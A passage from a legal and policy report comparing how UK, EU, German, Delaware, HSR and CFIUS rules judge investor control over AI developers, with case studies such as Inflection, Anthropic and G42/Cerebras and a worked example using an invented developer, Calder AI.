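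So in the authority's view, a very large new investment did not give Microsoft more influence of the relevant kind. The decision dates from 23 September 2023, and the Bundeskartellamt (2023) published its case summary on 15 November, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The decision therefore does not cover Microsoft's part in what followed.

### Material influence in the United Kingdom

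The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review the acquisition of any of three levels of control over a company, and can review again if the acquirer later moves to a higher level. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes these levels. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's policy materially. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of votes, and legal control normally requires a majority. The CMA sees no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and in 2025 it judged Microsoft's power over OpenAI to be material influence.

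Under its guidance, the CMA presumes material influence when an investor has more than 25% of the votes, because that is enough to block special resolutions, which need 75% of the votes cast. It may examine any holding of 15% or more, and sometimes a smaller one if the investor also has, for example, a seat on the board. The broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its rival ITV in 2006, and the UK authorities found that this gave it material influence. A holding of that size can block a special resolution if turnout is below about 72%.

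Other sources of influence do not depend on votes. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several from the guidance. Other shareholders may defer to an investor's expertise. A lender could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company follows a certain policy. The company may also become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects the investor to object. Unlike Delaware's statutory definition, UK merger law can therefore treat economic pressure as a form of control.

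It is hard to predict how such a broad test will be applied, and in January 2026 the government began consulting on legislation to make it more certain. A definition tied closely to votes and formal vetoes would probably put most existing AI partnerships beyond the CMA's reach. In January 2025, the government had already raised another threshold for review, the target's UK turnover, from £70 million to £100 million. Deals that don't exceed that threshold can still qualify if they meet one of the tests based on the companies' share of supply.

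### The CMA's four decisions of 2024

In 2024 the CMA ruled on four deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It withheld some of the figures at the companies' request.

| Deal and date of decision | Stake | Rights | Supply terms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral, 17 May | €15 million of convertible bonds, worth under 1% of the shares | No board seat, no special vetoes | A modest part of Mistral's computing; non-exclusive distribution | No material influence |
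| Microsoft and Inflection, 4 September | No takeover of the company; Microsoft was already an investor | Almost all the staff, and a licence to the intellectual property | Non-exclusive licence; more credit for Inflection; temporary technical support from its former staff | A merger, but no harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic, 27 September | $4 billion of notes, convertible into non-voting shares | Consultation on significant business issues | Amazon is the primary cloud provider; supply and distribution are non-exclusive | Too small for review in the UK; influence undecided |
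| Alphabet and Anthropic, 19 November | Non-voting shares and convertible notes; percentage withheld | Consultation on significant business issues; no board seat | Non-exclusive computing and distribution | No material influence |

Outside groups disagreed sharply before the decisions. Article 19 (2024), a free-expression campaign group, told the CMA that large technology companies had deliberately structured these deals to gain control of start-ups without attracting scrutiny. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, replied in the Anthropic case that Amazon was taking a minority stake with no exclusivity and that Anthropic would remain a separate company.

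Mistral, a French developer, was the easy case. Other investors held far more of the company, and Microsoft's €15 million was part of a €120 million bond issue. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a supply contract could confer material influence only if it made the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier could influence its commercial policy. Signs of such dependence include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it can sell its own technology. Mistral used other cloud companies and did not need Microsoft's consent for its plans. The law firm Weil highlighted this reasoning because the CMA had previously tested the limits of material influence mainly on minority shareholdings.

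Google's relationship with Anthropic was much closer. By late 2022 Google had bought a 10% stake for $300 million, and in 2023 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more (Jackson, 2024, *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*). A side letter, first signed in October 2022, also let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment.

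The CMA accepted that consultation rights could give an investor influence over a company's commercial policy, but found that they probably did not here, because other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want the same things as Google. Anthropic also bought most of what it needed from more than one source. Amazon was its main cloud provider, it sold its models through several channels, and it kept raising money from other investors. The CMA read many internal documents and found frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters, but no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

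This is fairly good evidence, since few outsiders see such documents. The finding depends on Anthropic having two large, competing suppliers. If either became indispensable, the same contracts could lead to a different finding.

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, though it said that Amazon's supply agreements and consultation rights could contribute to such influence. It lacked jurisdiction either way, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant product or service. Anthropic has since grown so much that a new deal would be unlikely to escape review on those grounds. Reopening the old deal would be harder, because the CMA normally has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public.

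In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a licence to its intellectual property. Microsoft argued that this was ordinary recruitment, because each employee had decided individually and Inflection still existed and owned its products. The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), reasoning that a business consists of its activities, not the legal entity that carries them on. A team and its know-how could be enough to count as a business, because AI products soon become obsolete without the people who develop them. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had very few UK users and its rivals did not regard it as a serious competitor.

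The other European authorities took much the same view of the hiring. Kowalski and colleagues reported that the Commission regarded it as a concentration, the EU term for a merger, and the Bundeskartellamt called it a de facto takeover. Neither reviewed its effects, because the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds and Inflection did not do enough business in Germany.

The Inflection case matters because a company's safety commitments do not automatically apply to its staff's work when they join another company. An investor that could not persuade a developer to release a model might hire the team that built it, and the team could continue its work under the investor's safety rules. The developer's charter, trustees and shareholder votes would still govern the developer, but not the researchers who had left.

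### Commercial policy and safety decisions

Antitrust authorities examine influence over a company's commercial policy. In the Anthropic case, the CMA defined this as policy affecting the company's "behaviour... in the marketplace", including its strategic direction and its ability to achieve its commercial objectives. That definition covers the timing of a launch, but much less clearly the threshold at which a developer considers a model too dangerous to release. The published decision does not discuss whether Google could affect that threshold.

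The authorities also have little reason to object to the kind of override that would worry a safety researcher. If an investor pushed a developer to release a model six months early, customers would have one more product to choose from, and competition would normally increase. Section 7 and its European counterparts are aimed at the reverse, an investor holding back a rival's product. An agreement among several developers to delay a release would be more likely to attract an antitrust complaint, because it could amount to collusion.

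A finding of no control therefore doesn't show whether an investor can get a safety decision reversed. Even when a regulator finds material influence, the investor may never have tried to reverse one. The CMA's published decision on Google and Anthropic describes Google's right to consult on "significant business issues, including", but the list that follows, which is the most relevant detail, is blacked out. Readers cannot tell whether it includes model releases.

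## How does CFIUS decide?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign stakes for national security risks, uses a lower standard for control than Delaware's statute or the American antitrust filing rules. Under CFIUS's rules, an investor with 9% of a company's shares can count as controlling it, while an investor with a stake that small would rarely count as a controller under the other two.

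The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The other voting members are the heads of the Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The committee can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or recommend that the President suspend or prohibit it. The President can also order an investor to sell shares it already owns. Investors often withdraw from a deal before it reaches the President.

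Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because a cleared deal has "safe harbour" from later review (The National, *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year*, 2026). If the parties never file, CFIUS can review the deal years after it closes.

CFIUS reviews only deals involving foreign persons, so its control test doesn't apply to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, however much of OpenAI or Anthropic they own. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, define a foreign person as a foreign national, government or company, or any business that one of them controls. Foreign investors can also invest through American funds. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the example of a foreign investor who sits on a fund's advisory board but cannot control the fund's decisions, and has no access to or say in the company the fund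 invests in. That indirect stake falls outside the rules on non-controlling investments.

### The definition of control

eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". The power may be direct or indirect, so an investor cannot avoid the test by holding its shares through a chain of companies. It counts "whether or not exercised", as decisive influence does in EU law.

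The power can come from a majority of the votes or a "dominant minority", for which the rule sets no percentage. It can also come from board seats, proxy votes, a special share, a contract, a formal or informal arrangement with other investors to act together, or "other means".

The rule lists ten important matters. The table marks those that touch a developer's research, facilities or products.

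| Important matter | Research, facilities or products? |
| --- | --- |
| Selling, leasing or pledging principal assets, including intangible ones | Products, if the asset is a model |
| Reorganisation, merger or dissolution | Not directly |
| Closing, moving or substantially altering production, operational or research facilities | Research and facilities |
| Major spending, new shares or debt, dividends, the operating budget | Research and facilities, through the computing budget |
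| Choosing new business lines or ventures | Products |
| Entering, ending or not fulfilling significant contracts | Facilities and products, through cloud and sales contracts |
| Policies on non-public technical, financial or other proprietary information | Research, including the security of models |
| Appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers | Indirectly, since they decide on releases |
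| Appointing or dismissing employees with access to critical or other sensitive technology | Research |
| Amending the charter on any of these matters | Indirectly |

The list does not include the date of a product launch, but it extends to "any other similarly important matters", and the release of a developer's main model would probably qualify.

In the rule's worked examples, an investor can have control with little stock. A foreign private equity fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. A foreign company with 9% has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. At an AI developer, an investor could use that veto to keep a chief executive whom the board had decided to dismiss over safety. By contrast, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats has no control if its only other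 rights are the standard protections for minority investors.

Small holdings can also add up to control. In another example, an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors share the rest equally. The five control the company if they have informally agreed to vote together, but not otherwise. CFIUS also considers whether several investors answer to the same foreign state, which matters for Abu Dhabi because more than one of its state-backed funds has bought stakes in American AI developers.

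A holding of 10% or less is exempt from review as a control transaction only if the investor holds it solely for passive investment. An investor with a board seat or access to technical secrets does not qualify.

### Protections that do not amount to control

Six rights do not in themselves give a minority investor control:

- a veto over selling or pledging substantially all of the company's assets, or over a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation
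- a veto over contracts with majority investors or their affiliates
- a veto over guaranteeing those investors' obligations
- a right to buy more shares in a new issue, to keep the same percentage
- a veto over changes to the existing rights of the investor's own class of shares
- a veto over charter amendments on any of these subjects

Venture investors often negotiate for additional rights, such as vetoes over large loans or a new class of senior shares. CFIUS considers these case by case, and raising equity or debt is one of the ten important matters. A foreign investor may therefore have to accept fewer protective provisions than an American fund in the same round.

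The launch-schedule clause in the Calder AI example is not among the six protections either. If Calder's investor were foreign, the clause would probably make the investor a controller even if it held only 1% of the shares.

### Covered investments

Until 2018 CFIUS could generally review a stake in a company only if it could lead to foreign control. Congress then extended the committee's reach, and the Treasury put the change into effect in February 2020 through Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). CFIUS can now also review a *covered investment*, a non-controlling stake in a business that works with critical technologies or certain critical infrastructure, or that holds sensitive personal data about Americans. The regulations call such a company a TID business, for technology, infrastructure and data. The stake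 must give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to material non-public technical information
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure

CFIUS has no minimum size for the stakes it can review. In one example in the regulations, a 4% stake qualifies because it comes with access to the source code of a pipeline's control system. In another, a company tells a 5% investor that it has completed a prototype but gives no technical details, and this does not count as access. So a developer could tell a foreign shareholder that it had finished training a model, but sharing its training methods might bring the stake under review.

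*Involvement* includes giving input into a final decision or advising the person who makes it. A right to do either counts even if the investor never uses it. *Substantive decisionmaking* covers subjects such as corporate strategy, research budgets, supply arrangements and cybersecurity. A foreign investor with consultation rights like Google's at Anthropic might have made a covered investment, provided the consultation extended to critical technologies or personal data.

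The rule mentions decisions on the "release" of critical technologies. In export law, that word usually means disclosing technology to foreigners, so it may not cover the launch of a chatbot whose workings stay secret. Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, would be a release in both the ordinary and the export-law sense.

The rules on covered investments exempt qualifying investors from a few allied countries, which in early 2026 were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but not Japan, Singapore or the Gulf states. An investment is also covered only if the investor acquires equity, which includes notes convertible into shares. A foreign company that only rented data centres to a developer would not be making a covered investment, even if the developer could not operate without them.

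Parties must file in two main situations, subject to exceptions listed in the eCFR. The first is when an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government acquires 25% or more of the votes in a TID business. The second is when the business makes critical technology that it would need government authorisation to export to the investor, and the deal brings control, covered-investment rights or a sufficiently large voting stake.

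### Is a frontier developer a sensitive business?

The regulations identify critical technologies by referring to other lists, mainly of weapons and of goods and technologies under export control. The regulations themselves do not list AI models, so whether a model counts as a critical technology depends largely on export rules.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to its export control list. It cited regional stability, and items controlled for that reason count as critical technologies for CFIUS. The rule would have put the largest developers clearly within the committee's reach. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Without that control, model weights alone probably do not make a developer a TID business.

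Other products might, such as the AI chips OpenAI has been designing with Broadcom, because the most powerful AI chips are under export control for reasons of regional stability. xAI's case is easier because its parent, SpaceX, makes rockets, which have long been subject to arms and export controls.

Personal data is the more reliable basis for review. A company qualifies if it holds identifiable data in certain categories and either has that data on more than a million people or tailors products to national security agencies. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot are not a listed category. The provision on private messages covers communications between users, on services that mainly exist for that purpose. But health data and data that could reveal financial distress are both listed. With hundreds of millions of users, a popular chatbot very likely collects both on more than a million people.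 OpenAI and Anthropic also introduced features in early 2026 that let users connect their health records.

If personal data were the only basis for reviewing an investment in a developer, an investor could study an unreleased model's design without triggering a review, because the rules define material non-public technical information by reference to critical technologies and infrastructure. Getting a board observer's seat would still trigger a review, even if the observer learned nothing technical.

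### G42 and Cerebras

The best-documented AI case concerns Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large chips for training and running models. According to Cerebras's 2024 registration document, a fund affiliated with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, agreed in May 2024 to buy 22,851,296 Cerebras shares at $14.66 each, or about $335 million. If G42 or its partners placed a single order worth more than $500 million, G42 could also buy shares worth 10% of the order at a 17.5% discount. Both purchases depended on regulatory approval.

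G42 already provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the share sale to G42. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and withdrew the notice on the grounds that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over sales of non-voting securities.

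That argument was stronger on control than on covered investments. Without votes, G42 would have found it harder to determine Cerebras's decisions. But the covered-investment rule also applies to non-voting equity, and Cerebras makes the kind of advanced chip that export rules restrict. CFIUS might still have been able to review a non-voting stake that came with an observer's seat or access to technical secrets. It is not public whether G42's stake came with either.

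The review continued after the change. *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024) summarised a Reuters report that the review would probably postpone a stock market listing planned for October 2024. The delay lasted into the following spring, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). CFIUS did not comment, and neither side published any conditions.

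Giving up votes would have done little to reduce G42's practical influence, because G42 provided most of Cerebras's revenue and could still apply economic pressure. CFIUS has no general power to review sales contracts.

Cerebras later stopped listing G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (December 2025). Cerebras's April 2026 filing also omits G42 from *Principal Stockholders*, its list of holders above 5%. That list includes Alpha Wave, an investment group with an American manager. The general partner of one Alpha Wave fund is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

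Non-voting shares can sometimes become voting shares. In a May filing, Cerebras (2026) described a non-voting class that converts into ordinary shares with one vote each. CFIUS can review a later change in a foreign investor's rights if the change could lead to control or to a covered investment, so a conversion might bring an old stake back before the committee.

### The FTX shares in Anthropic

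The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had bought nearly 8% of Anthropic for about $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. The largest buyer, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, paid about $500 million.

Press reports in March 2024 said that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, that the shares for sale had no voting rights, and that Anthropic's founders had a right to object to buyers. If those reports are right, the company excluded the Saudi buyers without an order from CFIUS. A developer can screen its shareholders more strictly than the government does, but it can also relax its own policy when it needs money.

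### Sovereign funds and SoftBank

Anthropic did change its policy on Gulf money. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei argued for taking purely financial investment from the region. He acknowledged that investors who might put more money into later rounds could gain soft power, which would make their other requests harder to refuse. CFIUS's definitions mostly don't cover this risk. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX, an AI investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

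SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is the largest foreign shareholder in OpenAI, with about 11% at the end of 2025. It committed another $30 billion in February 2026. A holding of that size could count as control under CFIUS's rules if it came with certain vetoes. But OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors, and SoftBank has no publicly known veto over releases.

SoftBank had financial leverage over OpenAI's structure because it could reduce a funding package of up to $40 billion, agreed in March 2025, to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure, so the condition may not have changed the outcome. A similar condition tied to a model's launch, like the one Calder AI faced, might not count as control under CFIUS's rules.

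The table separates reviews that a party has confirmed from those known only through the press.

| Investor and company | Known terms | Status of any CFIUS review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42 and Cerebras | $335 million of shares, changed to non-voting | Confirmed by Cerebras, which announced clearance in March 2025 |
| Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco fund, and the chip start-up Rain AI | A minority stake | Press reports in 2023 that CFIUS made the fund sell |
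| Mubadala and Anthropic | About $500 million of FTX's shares, reportedly non-voting | No public confirmation found |
| Qatar's fund, GIC, MGX and Anthropic | Shares of large funding rounds in 2025 and 2026 | No public confirmation found |
| MGX and OpenAI | Part of the October 2024 round | No public confirmation found |
| SoftBank and OpenAI | About 11% at the end of 2025 | No public confirmation found |
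| MGX, Qatar's fund, the Saudi company Humain and xAI | Stakes in xAI before SpaceX acquired it in 2026 | No public confirmation found |

CFIUS may have reviewed and cleared some of the deals listed without a confirmed review, or the investors may have limited their rights to avoid a review. The law generally forbids the committee to disclose filings, so the public usually learns of a filing only when a company announces it or someone leaks it.

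### When the government gains a say

CFIUS can clear a risky deal if the parties sign a *mitigation agreement*, a binding contract with the government that reduces the risk. The agreement may bar foreign shareholders from accessing certain technology, require American security officers, or require government approval of a director. It can therefore give officials power inside a company in which the government owns no shares.

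SoftBank accepted terms of this kind when it bought control of the telephone company Sprint in 2013. The government gained the right to approve an independent director responsible for security and to review some of Sprint's equipment purchases. The terms of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025 went much further. They gave the President a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the President appoint a director and veto moving production abroad or closing certain plants.

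In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel slabs to its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, the Commerce Secretary had warned the company that the President would use the golden share to block the plan. The government had apparently overridden a business decision through a veto it gained from a foreign-investment review.

No frontier developer has publicly disclosed an agreement like this. Such an agreement could strengthen a safety commitment, for example by requiring the developer to protect its model weights and letting the government inspect the protections. A veto over closing research facilities or changing suppliers could also give officials leverage over decisions that have little to do with foreign ownership. CFIUS can impose terms only where there is a foreign investment to review. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over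 limits on the use of its models arose instead from the government's position as a customer.

Since February 2025, White House policy has favoured narrower agreements with concrete steps that companies can finish by a set date. The golden share does not fit that policy well because it has no general expiry date.

### The fast track for known investors

The same policy called for faster reviews of investors from allied and partner countries. Pillsbury notes that the policy explicitly covered sovereign wealth funds investing in advanced technology, provided they do not partner with America's adversaries. The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and asked for public comments on 9 February 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026).

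Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the proposed criteria do not limit the scheme to named countries. Applicants would need a history of dealing with CFIUS and a clean compliance record. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, they could also have only limited ties to adversary countries through their ownership, management, staff and supply chains. A Gulf fund that met these conditions could qualify.

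The programme was still a pilot in September 2026, and officials expected it to launch fully early in 2027. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told The National that the committee would examine frequent investors in advance, so that it would only have to review the terms of each deal. The formal timetable would not change, and the Treasury has kept the pilot's participants confidential.

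Advance vetting is better suited to establishing who an investor is than to judging control, which depends on the vetoes, board seats and access in each deal. It may also miss investors further up the ownership chain. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German company's bid for another German company with U.S. operations. CFIUS raised concerns because a Chinese investment firm owned the bidder.

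## Would the three laws give the same answer about the same investor?

The three laws would often give different answers. Suppose Calder AI, the invented developer, has 100 million shares worth $50 billion in total. Eastmere, an invented cloud company, owns 20 million non-voting shares, or 20% of the total. It sends an observer to meetings of Calder's eight directors but has no say in choosing them. Calder needs Eastmere's written consent to merge or to sell substantially all its assets. Calder runs 30% of its computing in its own data centres and must rent the other 70% from Eastmere under a five-year exclusive contract.

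Calder is also holding back a model that failed a safety test, and Eastmere would like it on sale.

### Eastmere under each test

Delaware's statute is the quickest to apply. Eastmere has no votes and cannot fill any board seats, so it is not a controlling stockholder, and the supply contract makes no difference. The older case law would probably have led to the same result, because it required a minority holder to have "formidable voting and managerial power" (quoted in Troutman Pepper, 2021), and Eastmere has no voting power. A determined plaintiff could still have cited Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book shaped American thinking on control. They thought control could conceivably exist without any shareholding, according to the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026).

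Eastmere does not have control under the American antitrust filing rules (HSR), which require at least 50% of the voting securities or the contractual power to name at least 50% of the directors. It holds no voting securities and has no contractual power to name directors. It did not have to file when it bought its shares, although they cost billions of dollars.

Eastmere probably does not control Calder under the EU test. It has no votes, and its veto over a sale of the company is an ordinary investor protection. Under European Commission guidance (2008), a contract can confer control by itself only if it gives the investor much the same power over management and resources as buying the company would. The contract must also last a very long time, as with the guidance's examples of management contracts lasting 8 to 15 years. Eastmere's five-year supply contract meets neither condition. The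 strongest argument for control is that economic dependence combined with a structural link can confer it in exceptional cases, and Eastmere has both a vital supply contract and a 20% stake. The Commission would probably reject that argument because Calder sets its own budget and chooses its own managers.

In the UK, the CMA would probably find that Eastmere has material influence over Calder. Eastmere has no votes, so the presumption of influence above 25% of votes does not apply. But the CMA can also find influence where a developer depends heavily on a supplier of computing, particularly an exclusive one, and Calder cannot rent servers from anyone else for five years. Eastmere does not have de facto control, because Calder still decides which models to build.

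CFIUS has jurisdiction only if Eastmere is foreign. The committee would first consider control, where the wording of the sale veto matters. The eCFR lists a veto over selling substantially all the assets among the protections that do not in themselves confer control, but it does not list a veto over a merger, so CFIUS would judge that case by case. The committee might also treat the computing contract as a means of deciding Calder's spending, though none of the rule's worked examples involves a supplier.

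CFIUS could review the stake even if it did not find that the investor had control. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, an observer's seat is enough for a covered investment if Calder's technology or data makes the company a sensitive business.

The table compares the tests but omits the size requirements, which can decide whether an authority looks at a deal at all. Under the main rule in the EU's Merger Regulation (reprinted in European Commission, 2021), the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million within the EU.

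| Test | Question asked | Threshold | Does unexercised power count? | Do contracts and dependency count? | What follows from a finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware, section 144 | Does the holder have a majority owner's power? | Most of the votes, a right to fill most board seats, or one third of the votes plus managerial authority | Yes, on the statute's wording; some older rulings required actual use | A contractual right to fill most of the board does; dependency alone does not | Duties to other shareholders; conflicted deals need independent approval or must be fair |
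| HSR | Do the two companies count as one for filing purposes? | 50% of the votes, or a contractual right to name 50% of directors | Yes | Only a right to name directors | The authorities count the two companies' holdings together |
| EU | Could the investor determine or block strategic decisions? | No fixed percentage | Yes, if the investor could really use it | Long contracts over management do; dependency does in exceptional cases | Large deals must wait for clearance |
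| UK | Could the investor materially affect commercial policy? | No fixed percentage; the CMA presumes influence above 25% of the votes | Yes | Both do | The CMA can review the deal and act if it harms competition |
| CFIUS, control | Could a foreign person decide important matters? | No fixed percentage | Yes, expressly | Contracts do; dependency might, as "other means" | The committee can impose conditions; the President can block the deal |
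| CFIUS, covered investment | Does a foreign stake in a sensitive business bring access, a board role or involvement in decisions? | Any equity plus one of those rights | Yes | Rights granted by contract do; dependency does not | The same as for control |

### Changing one term at a time

**Votes.** Suppose Eastmere's shares carry about 2.15 votes each and everyone else's carry one. Eastmere then has 35% of the votes with the same 20% of the equity.

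In Delaware this takes Eastmere over the one-third threshold, but to be a controller it would also need managerial authority. Laster traces the importance of 35% to the Cysive case, in which the 35% holder was also the company's founder, chief executive and chairman. Eastmere holds no office at Calder, so it probably still isn't a controller. A small stake used to be enough if the holder also ran the company. In 1938 the Court of Chancery found that Charles Guth, who would fall outside the present definition, controlled the confectionery company Loft with about 11% of its stock because he was also its president and chairman.

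HSR control still requires 50%, but Eastmere would now have to file because it would acquire voting shares worth far more than the minimum.

The EU answer depends on turnout at shareholders' meetings. If holders of 80% of the votes take part, Eastmere casts 44% of the votes cast and can be outvoted. If only 65% take part, its share rises to 54% and it has control. The lowest controlling stake in The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a guide to EU merger law, is 23.93%, in a company whose other shareholders were scattered and rarely attended meetings. Eastmere could also gain control without doing anything, for example if another large shareholder sold its stake.

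The CMA would now presume material influence. CFIUS could well regard a foreign Eastmere as a dominant minority holder, and therefore a controller, if no other shareholder came close to 35%. Eastmere would also exceed the 25% voting threshold for a substantial interest in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. If a foreign government held a large enough stake in Eastmere, eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* would normally require the parties to file.

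The votes bring Eastmere much closer to being able to replace the people who are holding back the model. At 80% turnout, it needs only about a ninth of the other votes cast to win an election. Removing directors between elections is harder. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a majority of all shares entitled to vote, including those not voted, so Eastmere would need almost a quarter of all the other votes.

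**Half the board.** Eastmere again has no votes, but the other shareholders sign a contract to elect four directors that Eastmere chooses. Four of eight seats is enough for control under the HSR rules, but it is one short of a majority, so Eastmere is still not a controlling stockholder under Delaware law. A fifth seat, or an extra vote for one of its four directors, would make it one.

Because a board acts by majority, Eastmere's directors could now block the budget or the appointment of a chief executive. Under EU law, such a veto gives Eastmere decisive influence. In the UK, it would normally give Eastmere material influence rather than de facto control, which requires the power to determine policy. If Eastmere were foreign, CFIUS would very probably find that it had control.

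But four directors cannot pass a resolution to release the model. A tied vote blocks the launch if Calder's rules require the board to approve a release, but not if they let managers launch unless the board votes for a delay.

**Exclusivity.** Eastmere still supplies 70% of Calder's computing, but Calder is now free to rent from Eastmere's competitors. Only the UK answer is likely to change. The CMA would ask whether Calder could switch suppliers in practice, and it might still find material influence if the competitors had no spare chips. If Eastmere were foreign, its stake would still be a covered investment because of the observer's seat.

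**Model weights.** Eastmere receives a copy of Calder's model weights and the right to run the models for its own customers. This changes nothing under Delaware's definition or the HSR control test. The CMA would treat the licence as another possible source of influence. Under the EU guidance, an exclusive licence can amount to the acquisition of a business if it transfers the activity that earns the revenue, but a non-exclusive licence alone cannot.

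If Eastmere is foreign, its access to the weights matters to CFIUS mainly when Eastmere has given up the observer's seat. The stake could then still be a covered investment, but only if the weights help someone design or produce a critical technology, under the definition in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*.

This change hardly affects the legal answers, but it may matter most for safety, because Eastmere could sell the withheld model itself unless the licence excludes unreleased models.

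Each column below changes only one of the original terms. The last row assumes that Calder is a sensitive business under the CFIUS rules.

| Test | Original terms | 35% of votes | Half the board | No exclusivity | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware | No | Probably no | No | No | No |
| HSR control | No | No, but a filing is due | Yes | No | No |
| EU decisive influence | Probably no | Yes if turnout is below 70% | Yes | No | Probably no |
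| UK material influence | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably yes |
| CFIUS, American Eastmere | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| CFIUS, foreign Eastmere | Covered investment; control uncertain | Probably control | Very probably control | Covered investment | Covered investment; control uncertain |

### Designing a stake around the thresholds

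The numerical thresholds are the easiest for investors to avoid. Eastmere could hold 49.9% of the votes without having control under HSR rules, or 33% without becoming a controlling stockholder in Delaware. With non-voting shares, it could own most of Calder's equity and stay below both thresholds. Those shares need not be hard to sell, because some non-voting shares, including Anthropic's, generally turn into voting shares when an outsider buys them.

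A stake designed to avoid one test may still meet another. Eastmere would still fall under CFIUS's test if it gave up its votes but kept the observer's seat, and under the CMA's if it gave up the seat but kept the exclusive contract. The European Commission guidance says that the meaning of control in other areas of law is "not necessarily decisive" for mergers, so an investor cannot rely on one authority's favourable answer when dealing with another.

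If Eastmere were American and gave up both the seat and the exclusivity, it would probably meet none of the tests, though some doubt would remain in the UK. It would still supply 70% of Calder's computing, and Calder's managers would still worry about upsetting it. By contrast, CFIUS could review the stake of a foreign fund with 1% of the shares and an observer's seat, even though the fund might have no way to get a model released.

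### Two labels in company filings

Company accounts also use the term *significant influence*, which American accounting rules generally presume when an investor holds 20% or more of a company's voting stock. The investor then normally uses the *equity method*, recording its share of the company's profits and losses in its own accounts. If Eastmere used this method and Calder lost $5 billion, Eastmere would report a loss of about $1 billion. The presumption would not apply to Eastmere's non-voting shares, though accountants also consider board representation, large transactions between the companies and technological dependency. Under Nasdaq rules, a *controlled company* is one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, and it is exempt from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic, whose votes are split between a trust and the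 co-founders' company, used this term in its prospectus. Significant influence determines how an investor reports its share of earnings, and controlled-company status determines which listing rules apply, so neither settles who controls a developer's decisions.

### What a test for safety decisions would need to cover

None of these tests depends on who can change a release decision. Apart from CFIUS's test for covered investments, which considers what a business makes and what data it holds, they would give the same answers about Eastmere if Calder made accounting software. A test aimed at safety would have to ask at least four things:

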